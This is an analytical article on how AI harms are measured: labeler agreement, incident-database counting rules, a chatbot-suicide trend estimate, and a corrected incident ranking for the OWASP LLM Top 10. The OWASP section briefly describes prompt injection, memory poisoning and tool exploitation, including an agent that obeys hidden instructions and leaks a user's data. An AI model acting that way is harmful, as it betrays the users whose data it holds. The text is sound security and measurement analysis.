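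Published datasets also look more reliable than live monitoring would be, because researchers remove difficult cases and weak labelers. *CLAIM* tried to keep only dialogues on which most labelers agreed. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) accepted only labelers who matched at least 85% of the existing labels on a 100-dialogue test. This filtering is sensible for building training data, but a classifier will probably show higher sensitivity and specificity on the filtered data than on real conversations, which include the disputed cases.

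Models have similar trouble with other harms that depend on context. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts and a language model judged 100 counseling dialogues. The model agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, which the paper calls strong alignment, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The model caught more than 90% of the dialogues that the experts considered harmful, so much of the disagreement must come from dialogues that it flagged but the experts considered harmless.

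Average agreement can hide weak agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three language models' labels with a human consensus on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Average kappa was 0.66, but it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across models and individual criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion or stigmatized the user.

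### Graders who revise their criteria

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that labelers often don't know their criteria before they start, although all these tests rely on their knowing them. The team built a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output, and noticed that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what their criteria are. They called this **criteria drift**. Some criteria even seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen.

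In monitoring, a category can drift even when the codebook doesn't change. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 conversations over two weeks, and 50 of them, spread evenly, contain polite pressure for money. In the first week she passes the 25 she sees because they aren't rude. By the second week she has recognized the pattern, and she flags the other 25. Her judgment has improved, but a chart of her flags would make it look as if a new kind of abuse had appeared in the second week. She could correct this by reviewing the first week's conversations again.

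Replacing her with a model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Even if the model stays fixed, the person who writes its instructions learns from the queue, and each revision can move the boundary. A fixed model can also judge the same content differently in different languages. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated replies about regulated advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts agreed across six languages with an alpha of only 0.46, compared with 0.80 for violence and other obvious harms. A chatbot's measured harm rate could therefore change when it gains users in a new language, partly because the model judges that language differently.

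### When disagreement is worth keeping

Röttger and colleagues point out that disagreement among labelers can be informative as well as an error to reduce. They cite studies in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. In another study, people in eight countries agreed on how harmful support for mass murder is but disagreed strongly on how harmful sexually explicit language is. A majority vote discards these differences, along with the smaller group's views.

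Majority votes can also exaggerate a trend. Suppose five reviewers vote on every conversation. In the first month, 100 conversations get five votes for "harmful" and another 100 get two. The next month, the first group is unchanged and the second group gets three votes each. The number of conversations with a "harmful" majority doubles from 100 to 200, but the number of "harmful" votes rises only 14%, from 700 to 800. A developer who kept the individual votes would see that the increase comes entirely from contested cases.

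Keeping individual votes has limits. When reviewers follow their own judgment, an unusual vote may reflect a different belief or a careless reading, and you can't tell which from the vote alone. A few reviewers also can't represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. A developer also still needs one rule for deciding whether to block a message. Detailed guidelines are the better basis for tracking a harm over time, and storing the individual votes beside the final label lets someone check later whether a rise came from clear cases or disputed ones.

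## What public AI incident databases count

Before anyone sorts AI incidents by harm, the people who run public incident databases decide which events in the news are incidents and whether two articles describe one event or two. Labeling experiments don't involve these decisions because they start from a fixed set of texts.

People submit articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors check them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news automatically. A third collection is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). By mid-2026 AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, although both depend mainly on news reports and probably share many sources.

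### What counts as one incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors can usually treat a system as implicated if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. The test in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is whether the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led "directly or indirectly" to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

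| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that nearly happened | Incident | Usually a hazard |
| Harm that might happen | Issue | Hazard |
| Source | Articles and documents that people submit | Clusters of news articles from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Later articles about the same event | Editors attach them to the existing incident | Software attaches them for four days |
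| Harm categories | Several taxonomies side by side | One set of labels, assigned by a language model |

Suppose a scammer clones a woman's voice to ask her father for money, and a bank employee stops the transfer. AIID's editors would record this as an incident, because someone outside the AI system prevented the harm. Under the OECD's definitions, the same event would probably be a hazard, unless the attempt itself did some harm.

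Duplicates probably matter more. AIID's editors treat a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation as a later stage of the original incident. The OECD's software compares each new event with similar ones already in the monitor and uses a language model to decide whether to merge them. But the OECD warns that articles published after the four days are likely to become a separate event. The monitor could therefore count a death and a lawsuit over it a year later as two events.

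Press coverage can also change an event's label in the OECD monitor. The language models classify each article as well as the event, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If the models classify an event as an incident but two of its three articles as hazards, the event is labeled a hazard.

AIAAIC's name includes controversies and ordinary automation, which suggests a wider scope. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), AIID and AIAAIC differ so much in structure and detail that their data is hard to combine. Their sizes are also hard to compare, because AIID's report count is a count of articles. In 2022 AIID had more than 1,000 reports and AIAAIC had more than 850 entries, but at four or five articles per incident, AIID's reports would have covered roughly 200 to 250 incidents.

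One incident in AIID can also contain many harms. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) notes that some entries describe a single harm, while others cover several related events because journalists combined them into one story. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites an entry on a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Other Tesla crashes have their own entries. The 2026 guide also lets editors record a whole disinformation campaign as one incident and a notable episode within it as a separate one.

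The number of victims is even less certain than the number of incidents. Researchers used a language model to search AIID's 2025 records for people who lost money to deepfake investment scams. The search found 21 matching incidents and between 23 and 970,166 victims.

### Harm categories that come and go

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes CSET's harm taxonomy, the MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy, and a third that covers technical causes of failure. CSET designed the framework behind its taxonomy so that users could adapt the categories.

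CSET has used two versions of its taxonomy. The first, shown in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, covers about 100 incidents. Its psychological harm category has 18 incidents, just behind harm to social or political systems with 19. The second version adds the strict test for AI harm described earlier, which affects some sectors much more than others. In the AI Incident Database charts, 14 of 16 law enforcement incidents pass the test, but only 6 of 15 education incidents do. The two sectors have about the same number of incidents overall, but law enforcement has more than twice as many that pass.

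CSET developed and applied the second taxonomy from June 2022 until its annotation ended in June 2024. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed AIID in 2024, 214 of its more than 750 incidents had these labels. Hoffmann notes that CSET didn't choose the incidents it labeled at random, so she checked her conclusions against a random set of 200. CSET's labels are useful for studying how harm happens, but they can't show a trend for AIID as a whole or anything about 2025.

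The MIT tracker bases its severity scale on CSET's work. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* had 10 types of harm. The current version has 13, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. CSET's first list had a category for psychological harm, but the tracker's original 10 did not.

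In the meantime, the tracker may have classified such cases differently depending on their details. If a teenager had a breakdown after months of talking to a chatbot and injured herself, the incident could go under physical harm. If she didn't injure herself, the tracker's language model might have stretched another category to fit, such as human rights, or rated the incident "negligible" on all ten scales, because that rating includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. With a psychological scale, the model might rate the same incident severe. The number of incidents with at least one severe rating would then rise even though no new incident had occurred.

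Cases of child sexual exploitation are less likely to have gone unnoticed because they plainly violate human rights, so the new category probably separates out harms that the tracker already recorded elsewhere. The old category's count will not necessarily fall, since the tracker rates every incident on every scale.

These additions affect comparisons with old charts more than they affect charts drawn from the current tracker. The tracker rates every incident in AIID, including those from before the change, so old and new incidents should have the same 13 scales. But someone who compares a chart saved under the ten categories with today's version will see differences caused by the added categories rather than by new harm.

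AIID doesn't treat its own tags the same way. The October 2026 guide adds terms such as privacy, environmental quality and epistemic integrity to the vocabulary for harmed interests. Editors apply the guide to new incidents and those they are actively revising, but leave broad cleanup of older records to planned projects. Until someone does that work, a chart of harm to epistemic integrity could show a steep rise from October 2026 simply because editors have started using the tag.

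### Self-harm: from 77 incidents to three

The developers of SORT, a monitoring framework, used both databases to study how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. SORT stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe, which an analyst must define before counting anything. In this study, the subject was chatbot users in the United States, and the opportunity was a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The risk event was an undesired chatbot reply, and the timeframe was 2024 compared with 2025.

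The researchers first searched the OECD monitor for American incidents in which a chatbot or content generator was linked to death, injury or psychological harm. They found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but many were duplicates or composite stories, meaning articles about chatbots' general tendency to give bad answers about suicide. Removing these left one suicide in 2024 and three cases in 2025. Their count of people harmed rose from one to four.

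Even the rise from one case to three shows very little. The researchers estimate that the number of risky conversations tripled between the two years, so three cases is what one would expect if the risk per conversation had stayed the same. Chance alone could also easily produce a difference this small. Under the framework's rule for searches done by a language model, the analyst should draw no conclusion if either year has fewer than three matches. The raw OECD matches would have met that threshold, but the cleaned ones would not.

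The harm count in AIID rose by a factor of between 10,000 and 100,000 because of two composite entries from 2025. One concerned signs of suicidal ideation, and the other assessed chatbot personas on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. Under the October 2026 guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifying particular events is an issue rather than an incident. An editor applying that rule might remove both entries from the incident count, which would eliminate most of the rise.

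The main problem was what got counted as an incident. A composite story can be about exactly the right harm and still not describe an event, so better labels wouldn't have helped much. In a small test on AI chatbot incidents, the language model that searched AIID agreed well with people about whether an incident matched the question, with an average kappa of 0.81 between the model and the human raters, compared with 0.68 among the humans.

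In November 2024, though, the OECD switched from an older machine-learning classifier to OpenAI's language models for labeling events. It has been relabeling earlier events with the new method, but any 2024 events it hadn't yet relabeled were labeled by a different classifier than the 2025 events.

### How the researchers reached "Mitigating"

The researchers considered the databases too incomplete to measure harmful replies, most of which never reach the news. They built an estimate from other figures instead:

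1. They scaled up ChatGPT's user numbers to cover all chatbots in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a conversation with signs of suicidal planning or intent in any week, a figure that OpenAI had published for ChatGPT.
3. They used OpenAI's tests of its models to estimate the share of undesired replies. They put it at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

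| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per risky conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The framework calls this pattern "Mitigating" because exposure is rising while harm per exposure is falling. The pattern would be "Escalating" if both were rising, "Receding" if both were falling, and "Concentrating" if exposure were falling while harm per exposure rose. Total harm can still rise under "Mitigating", and in this case 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024.

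The fall from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from the third step. The number of users and the 0.15% appear in both the harm and the exposure, so dividing harm by exposure cancels them and leaves the average share of undesired replies, with more weight on months with more users. The verdict is therefore mostly OpenAI's finding that its newer models reply better, applied to every other company's chatbot as well.

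Annual totals also hide changes within 2025. By the researchers' figures, about 31,000 conversations a week went badly in January 2024. If the number of users grew steadily, this rose to roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025, just before the share of undesired replies dropped, and fell to about 29,000 by December. Harm was higher in 2025 as a whole, but it was falling fast by the end of the year. The framework's developers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within one period.

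They gave "Mitigating" a probability of 58.6%. To calculate it, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A factor of two means a 95% chance that the true number is between half and double the estimate. They then drew random values from these ranges many times. The rate of harm should fall in about 85% of draws and rise in the other 15%. Subtracting the smaller share from the larger leaves about 70% to divide between "Mitigating" and "Escalating". "Escalating" received 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% went to "Unclassifiable".

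This probability depends heavily on the uncertainty factors, which the researchers estimated only roughly. The probability of "Mitigating" is about 78% with a factor of 1.5 for harm and about 39% with a factor of three. The method also samples harm and exposure independently, even though the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out, so in this respect the method exaggerates the uncertainty.

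### Whether stable biases cancel

The framework's developers argue that a verdict can be more reliable than the estimates behind it, because stable biases cancel when an analyst uses the same method to compare two periods. An error in the 0.15% share would cancel in this way. If the real share were 0.3% in both years, harm and exposure would both double, and neither trend would change.

The estimated share of undesired replies is harder to defend because it relies on different assumptions in each year. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so by late 2025 the result depended more on how other companies' chatbots behaved. If none of those chatbots had improved after July 2025, the rate of harm for the year would be roughly 44% instead of 33%. That is still well below the earlier 60%, so the estimate would still show a decline, but a smaller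 one.

The 60% figure for early 2024 is weaker because it is an extrapolation. OpenAI published no results for models older than GPT-4o. If those models gave fewer undesired replies than estimated, the improvement was smaller than it looks. ChatGPT's replies probably did improve in late 2025, but the estimate doesn't show how much safer chatbots in general became.

In 2024, 1 of the OECD's 8 matches was a distinct case of harm, compared with 3 of 77 in 2025. An analyst who applied the 2024 ratio to 2025 would have expected nearly ten cases. Journalists wrote many more general stories about chatbots and suicide in 2025, so the share of irrelevant matches grew along with public concern.

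### Headlines about rising incidents

The best-known claims that AI incidents are rising are based on AIID data. *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023. *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 for 2025, a further rise of 55%. Hoffmann also describes a surge, but the 279 incidents she cites are those that editors had added to the database since the start of 2025, which can include incidents from earlier years.

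Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that past totals keep changing for the same reason. Stanford gives the same 233 for 2024 in both editions, so it probably reused its original count. Doing so may be fairer, because each year's count then comes from soon after that year ended. An analyst who downloaded the data for both years in early 2026 would probably have found a smaller rise, because editors would have had an extra year to find incidents from 2024.

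The highest incident number in the AI Incident Database can exceed the total number of incidents because editors retire the numbers of duplicates. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* shows an Incident 1697, but the database may contain fewer than 1,697 incidents.

Daniel Atherton, an editor at AIID, told Booth (2026) that the rise in the incident count partly reflects greater media scrutiny, and that the reporting captures only a fraction of the harm people experience (*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). So the count could rise because journalists are finding more of the harm that was already happening.

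Growing use of AI explains another part of the rise in reported incidents. Self-driving cars show how large this effect can be, because US companies must report certain crashes whether or not journalists notice them. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But SORT estimates that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. The same crash can produce several reports, and the mileage is an estimate, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the crash rate to have risen.

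No single measure of use, such as miles driven, covers all the incidents in AIID's total, which include car crashes, fake legal citations and voice-cloning scams. For scams and cyberattacks, the natural denominator is the number of attempts, which criminals don't report. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. The rising totals are good evidence that more AI harm is reaching the public record, but they don't show that AI systems have become more dangerous per use.

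Trends in particular harms also depend on how incidents are categorized. Booth used the MIT tracker to report that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents involving malicious actors, particularly scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Misinformation counts as disinformation only if someone meant to deceive, which is often impossible to tell from a news article. If the language model classified more borderline cases as malicious use in 2025, that could explain some of the fall in misinformation. Borderline cases are unlikely to explain the eightfold rise, but press interest in deepfakes could explain more of it.

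Some reports track shares instead of counts. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news coverage into 14 themes and finds that the shares of some are growing while others are declining. A theme's share can decline even if its number of incidents doesn't. If a theme had 30 incidents in each of two years while the total rose from 233 to 362, its share would fall from 13% to 8%.

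The OECD monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, compared with a six-month average of 326. That month, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour and describes bans in Malaysia and Indonesia and an investigation in the United Kingdom. A four-day window tends to split a scandal with weeks of new developments into separate incidents. Some of the peak may therefore be one scandal counted many times, although each image could also have harmed a different person.

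What counts as one incident matters most when the source of the figures shifts from news reports to companies' internal records. In September 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report on security incidents at OpenAI and other companies, only days after the public had heard of dozens. Marcus notes that most of the incidents weren't known to have caused real-world harm, so many might not qualify for AIID at all. The reported count rose a thousandfold in a few days because outsiders learned of records that companies already had.

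## A study that corrects AI incident counts for labelling error

People who publish counts of AI incidents rarely correct them for labelling errors. In August 2026, two members of a security working group corrected theirs. They collected public records of AI incidents, estimated how often their classifier mislabelled them, and used those error rates to adjust the count for each risk category.

The working group belongs to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes "top ten" lists of risks to help developers and security staff set priorities. Its list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) used to be based entirely on practitioners' judgment. For the 2026 edition, according to ReversingLabs, incident data counted for a quarter of the weight and a vote for the rest. The two researchers wanted to know whether the vote matched the incident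 data. Their analysis isn't an official OWASP document, but OWASP (2026) describes the list as grounded in thousands of real incidents, so the quality of the counts matters to anyone who uses the list.

### Two kinds of record

The researchers gathered 7,714 records and sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. Nearly all of these, 6,297, came from CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV, three public databases of software vulnerabilities whose entries typically describe a flaw in a particular product. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, which collects AI harms and controversies of every kind. The researchers found the vulnerability records by searching for terms such as "AI" and "machine learning", which also bring up software that contains no language model.

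These numbers don't fit well with one of the researchers' explanations, which describes the records that matched none of their categories as harms such as mistaken facial recognition and biased hiring tools. There were 2,394 unmatched records, but AIAAIC supplied only 342 records in total. At least 2,052 must therefore have come from the vulnerability databases, and most of those are probably ordinary flaws in software that mentions AI.

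The same subtraction casts doubt on the count for "weaponized LLM abuse", the category for people who use AI to attack others. The researchers attribute its 863 incidents to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation. But at least 521 of them came from vulnerability databases, where deepfakes are unlikely to appear. The definition may well be too broad, but many of the incidents could also be misclassified.

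### Which classifier never answers "out of scope"

The study contains two descriptions of its classifier that seem to conflict. In the first, three language models vote on each record and can choose "out of scope" instead of one of the 20 categories, and the 2,394 records carry that label. In the second, the 2026 classifier never assigns that label.

The published files suggest that there are two sets of labels. A base classifier put each of the 6,639 records into one of the 20 categories, and three models separately voted on 6,142 of the same records. The figure of 2,394 comes from the vote. The ranking uses the counts from the base classifier, which never answers "out of scope".

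The base classifier must therefore get many records wrong. The researchers also made a gold set of 1,200 records, about 38% of which were out of scope. The base classifier mislabeled all of these out-of-scope records, so at most about 62% of its labels on the gold set can be right.

The project's author alone decided the correct labels for the whole gold set, first labeling each record from its text alone and then making a final decision after seeing the three models' votes. The first labels differed from the models' consensus on about 900 records (75%), and the final labels differed on 553. So in roughly 350 cases the reviewer switched to the models' answer after seeing it. The models may have caught something the reviewer missed, or the reviewer may have deferred to them. The researchers call the single reviewer their main limitation. A second reviewer would at least show how often two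 careful people disagree.

To measure precision, the researchers also checked 323 labels by hand, all on vulnerability records. Precision was 93% in the best category and 13% in the worst, where about seven of every eight records were mislabelled.

The weakest categories are those easily confused with similar ones. Suppose a chatbot reveals a password that its developer had put in its hidden instructions. This fits the entry for "hidden context exposure" in OWASP's list, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that exposed credentials also fall under a separate entry, "sensitive information disclosure". If a classifier has to pick one, a reviewer who would have picked the other will judge it wrong.

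### From a raw count to an estimated rate

The correction starts with the number of records that the classifier filed under a category. Multiplying by precision removes the records that don't belong there, and dividing by recall adds the ones that the classifier filed elsewhere:

estimated true count = raw count × precision ÷ recall

For example, suppose the classifier assigns 400 records to a category with 50% precision and 80% recall. Only 200 of the 400 belong there. Those 200 are 80% of all the true cases, so there are 250 true cases.

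Correcting for low precision lowers a count and correcting for missed cases raises it, so the corrected count exceeds the raw one only when recall is lower than precision. One passage of the study describes the direction differently, but a simple example confirms the arithmetic. If a classifier finds every true case but has a precision of 13%, the correction reduces a count of 400 to 52.

Nobody knows the precision and recall exactly, so the researchers used a Bayesian model that starts with a range of plausible values for each and narrows it using the hand-checked records. The model also allows counts to vary more than they would by chance alone, because one flaw in shared software can lead to several advisories. The researchers used the model to draw 16,000 sets of true rates compatible with the data. They ranked the categories in each set, then reported each category's median rank and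 the range that holds 90% of its ranks.

Most of the ranges span ten places or more, probably partly because so few records were checked by hand. Spread evenly over 20 categories, 323 checks come to about 16 each. If a reviewer checks 15 records and finds two correct, precision is 13%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 40%. A raw count of 400 could then contain from 7 to 160 true cases, not including any that were missed.

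Nobody checked the precision of the labels on the AIAAIC records, so the model uses a default that assumes almost nothing about it. Figures from the vulnerability records couldn't safely have been used instead, because precision changes with how common a category is. The base classifier's failure to answer "out of scope" is also most harmful here. Where precision has been measured, the correction removes irrelevant records along with other false positives, but nobody knows how many to remove from the AIAAIC records.

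### A deepfake with three correct labels

Measuring precision better wouldn't solve every problem, because some categories overlap by definition. One example from the study is a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation. It counts as misinformation because its content is false, as weaponized abuse because someone made it to do harm, and as "cross-modal safety bypass" because it works through video instead of text. The third label fits least well, since its name suggests tricking a model rather than voters, but the video does match the study's short definition.

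Suppose there are 200 clear cases of misinformation, 150 of weaponized abuse and 100 of cross-modal bypass, plus 150 political deepfakes that fit all three. If all the deepfakes are assigned to one category, that category will have the highest count, whichever one it is.

| How the coder files the deepfakes | Misinformation | Weaponized abuse | Cross-modal bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| By content | 350 | 150 | 100 |
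| By intent | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| By medium | 200 | 150 | 250 |

Each category comes first under one of the rules, although the incidents are the same. If the reviewer who makes the gold set follows the same rule as the classifier, precision and recall can both be 100% in all three rows. The correction then changes nothing and gives no basis for choosing between the rows. If the reviewer follows a different rule, the correction moves the counts toward the reviewer's choice, which is no more correct than the classifier's. The researchers acknowledge that their model can't correct for ambiguity that human reviewers found hard to resolve.

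OWASP's final list has no separate entry for cross-modal bypass. The researchers took four of the original 20 categories and added each one's incident rate to that of a broader entry, and Invicti reports that prompt injection now includes cross-modal attacks. It seems likely that the cross-modal count was added to prompt injection. If so, a political deepfake classified by its medium would have counted as evidence about prompt injection.

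Merging categories also raises their incident rank without any new incidents, because a broad category collects more records than a narrow one. Splitting a broad category would push both halves down the list. When the researchers merged two entries, they kept the better of the two expert ranks instead of adding the votes together.

### How the experts and the incidents rank the same risks

The vote and the incident record differ most on five categories. One is prompt injection, in which text given to a model changes its behavior in ways the developer didn't intend. Another is memory poisoning, which plants harmful material in what an AI agent remembers between sessions. A third is tool interface exploitation, which attacks the connections between a model and outside software.

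| Risk | Rank by experts (90% interval) | Rank by incidents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

The researchers measured overall agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance or moderately well. The interval is wide partly because the incident ranks are so uncertain and partly because the comparison could use only 17 of the 20 categories. The vote was also small. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), a commentary by one of the researchers, puts it at roughly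 29 practitioners. The hundreds often mentioned in accounts of the list are probably everyone who contributed to it.

There are at least three explanations for prompt injection's low place in the incident record. The official list, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, attributes it to good defenses: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This could be true, but public databases can't confirm it. On this reasoning, a low count is proof that defenses held off the danger, even though a high count would also have looked like proof of danger. Records of blocked attempts would be a better test.

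RockCyber instead argues that the databases miss prompt injections because of the kind of record they keep. A CVE entry describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. In a prompt injection, the model does what it was built to do with text it shouldn't have trusted, so there is often no version to name or patch to issue. On this account, the databases would miss these attacks even if nobody defended against them. RockCyber attributes the low kappa to the categories rather than to the experts.

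The third explanation is that prompt injection incidents are in the data under another category. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection as a route to other harms, including the disclosure of sensitive information. When an AI agent obeys hidden instructions and leaks a user's data, as in the earlier example, one coder will label the incident by its cause and another by its result. A classifier that can give only one label may well use the result, and sensitive information disclosure does rank near the top of the incident record. Nobody has published a count of how often this happened.

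Prompt injection's low rank is also less certain than it sounds. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, according to OWASP, prompt injection wouldn't make the top ten on raw incidents alone. The corrected estimate of 12th place is consistent with that, but its interval runs from 4th to 18th.

The low incident counts for memory poisoning and tool interface exploitation are easier to explain. These attacks are new, and it takes time for new kinds of attack to appear in public records. A ranking based only on incidents would put such threats near the bottom when a warning would be most useful.

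RockCyber advises companies to spend first where the vote and the incidents agree, as they do on sensitive information disclosure, and then to adjust for their own exposure. That seems sensible, but the two sources are a little less independent than RockCyber claims. Security practitioners read vulnerability advisories and news reports about AI, so the incidents have probably influenced their votes.

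### Whether a better classifier would change the order

The base classifier makes many mistakes, but it puts the categories in nearly the right order. The researchers ranked the categories on the gold set twice, first by the classifier's counts and then by the reviewer's final labels. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.918. It rose to 0.971 when they weighted the gold set to match the mix of categories in the full collection.

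The study also had four language models relabel the evaluation set to test whether any would do better than the base classifier. The rule for declaring a winner was fixed before any of the models ran. To win, a model had to beat the base classifier on balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, and pass a significance test.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
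| Base classifier | 0.863 |
| Llama 405B | 0.744 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 0.691 |

None of the alternatives beat the base classifier, and none clearly improved the order of the categories. Llama raised the correlation by 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.055. An ensemble raised it by 0.009, and that interval also included zero. The base classifier put too many incidents in a few popular categories, including misinformation, but after correction its estimates of their sizes were about as accurate as the ensemble's.

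This is good evidence that a ranking can stay much the same despite bad labels. Thousands of wrong labels can leave the order almost unchanged if the mistakes are spread widely enough, or if the large categories are much larger than the small ones. The test was also fair, because the researchers committed to the rule in advance and the result could have gone against them. They published the gold set with the reviewer's first and final labels, so others can recompute the results.

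A high correlation is weaker evidence that any single category is ranked correctly. Suppose a classifier ranks 20 categories and puts one 2nd that belongs 12th, but gets the order of the others right. The correlation is still 0.917, so a figure of 0.918 would be compatible with a serious error in the rank of misinformation, or of any other category a developer cares about.

Balanced accuracy also obscures the base classifier's worst fault, which is that it recognized none of the out-of-scope records, more than a third of the gold set. The measure gives every category the same weight, so mislabelling all the records in one category lowers the score very little. One of the four models recognized 49% of the out-of-scope records. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better.

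### What readers took from the misinformation count

Misinformation ranks second by incidents, and its interval of 1st to 5th is one of the narrowest in the study. That is surprising, because the researchers say the estimate is based on the AIAAIC records, where nobody measured precision. The interval also covers only the errors included in the model, so it leaves out uncertainty about definitions, such as which of three correct labels to give a deepfake.

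The study attributes the high count largely to deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. OWASP's official list, in the passage that Invicti quotes, instead describes the danger as a model's confident mistake feeding into a decision or another program, so that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by a software security company, goes further and concludes from the incident record that the most expensive failures are "the ones with no attacker in them at all".

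Someone who makes a political deepfake to deceive voters is an attacker. The study also ranked categories by how often incidents occurred, so it doesn't support a claim about which ones cost the most. But Mend.io's mistake is easy to make, because "misinformation" sounds like an honest error and the published rank doesn't show what kinds of cases the category includes.

The mistake could also lead to the wrong fix. OWASP's advice on misinformation, as listed by Infosecurity Magazine, includes basing a model's answers on current and authoritative sources and having it verify claims before it acts. This should help with a coding assistant that invents a security flaw, but it would not stop someone from deliberately making a fake video of a politician.

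The effect on the list was small. Misinformation moved from ninth place to seventh, and in the researchers' own blend of votes and incidents it reached the top five in fewer than one draw in twenty. ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders gave incident data a low weight so that one noisy year couldn't override practitioners' judgment. That weight limits the influence of accurate and inaccurate counts equally. Because the gold set is public, someone could check the labels more directly by reading the records labeled as misinformation and counting how many are deepfakes and how many are honest errors.

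## What AI companies' published monitoring figures can show

Companies that run chatbots have records of harm that never reach journalists or vulnerability databases, and some publish totals from them. These totals cover far more events than any public database, but companies rarely release the underlying conversations, so outsiders usually can't reread the cases as they could with the OWASP researchers' gold set. They have to judge a figure by what the company discloses about how it defines the label, what it counts and how it checks accuracy, and by whether the next release uses the same definition, unit and checks.

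### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress when they use ChatGPT.

| Subject | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs) | 0.01% (possible signs) |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
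| Attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (potentially heightened) | 0.03% (potentially heightened) |

The two suicide figures, one for messages and one for users, use different labels. A user who hints at suicidal thoughts without mentioning a plan adds to the message figure but not to the user figure. An analyst therefore can't combine the two to work out how much people at risk write to ChatGPT.

The three user figures also can't be added together to count the people showing signs of risk, because some users show signs of more than one kind, according to OpenAI. The figures are 1,500, 700 and 1,500 per million weekly users, so the number of different people could be anywhere from 1,500 to 3,700 per million.

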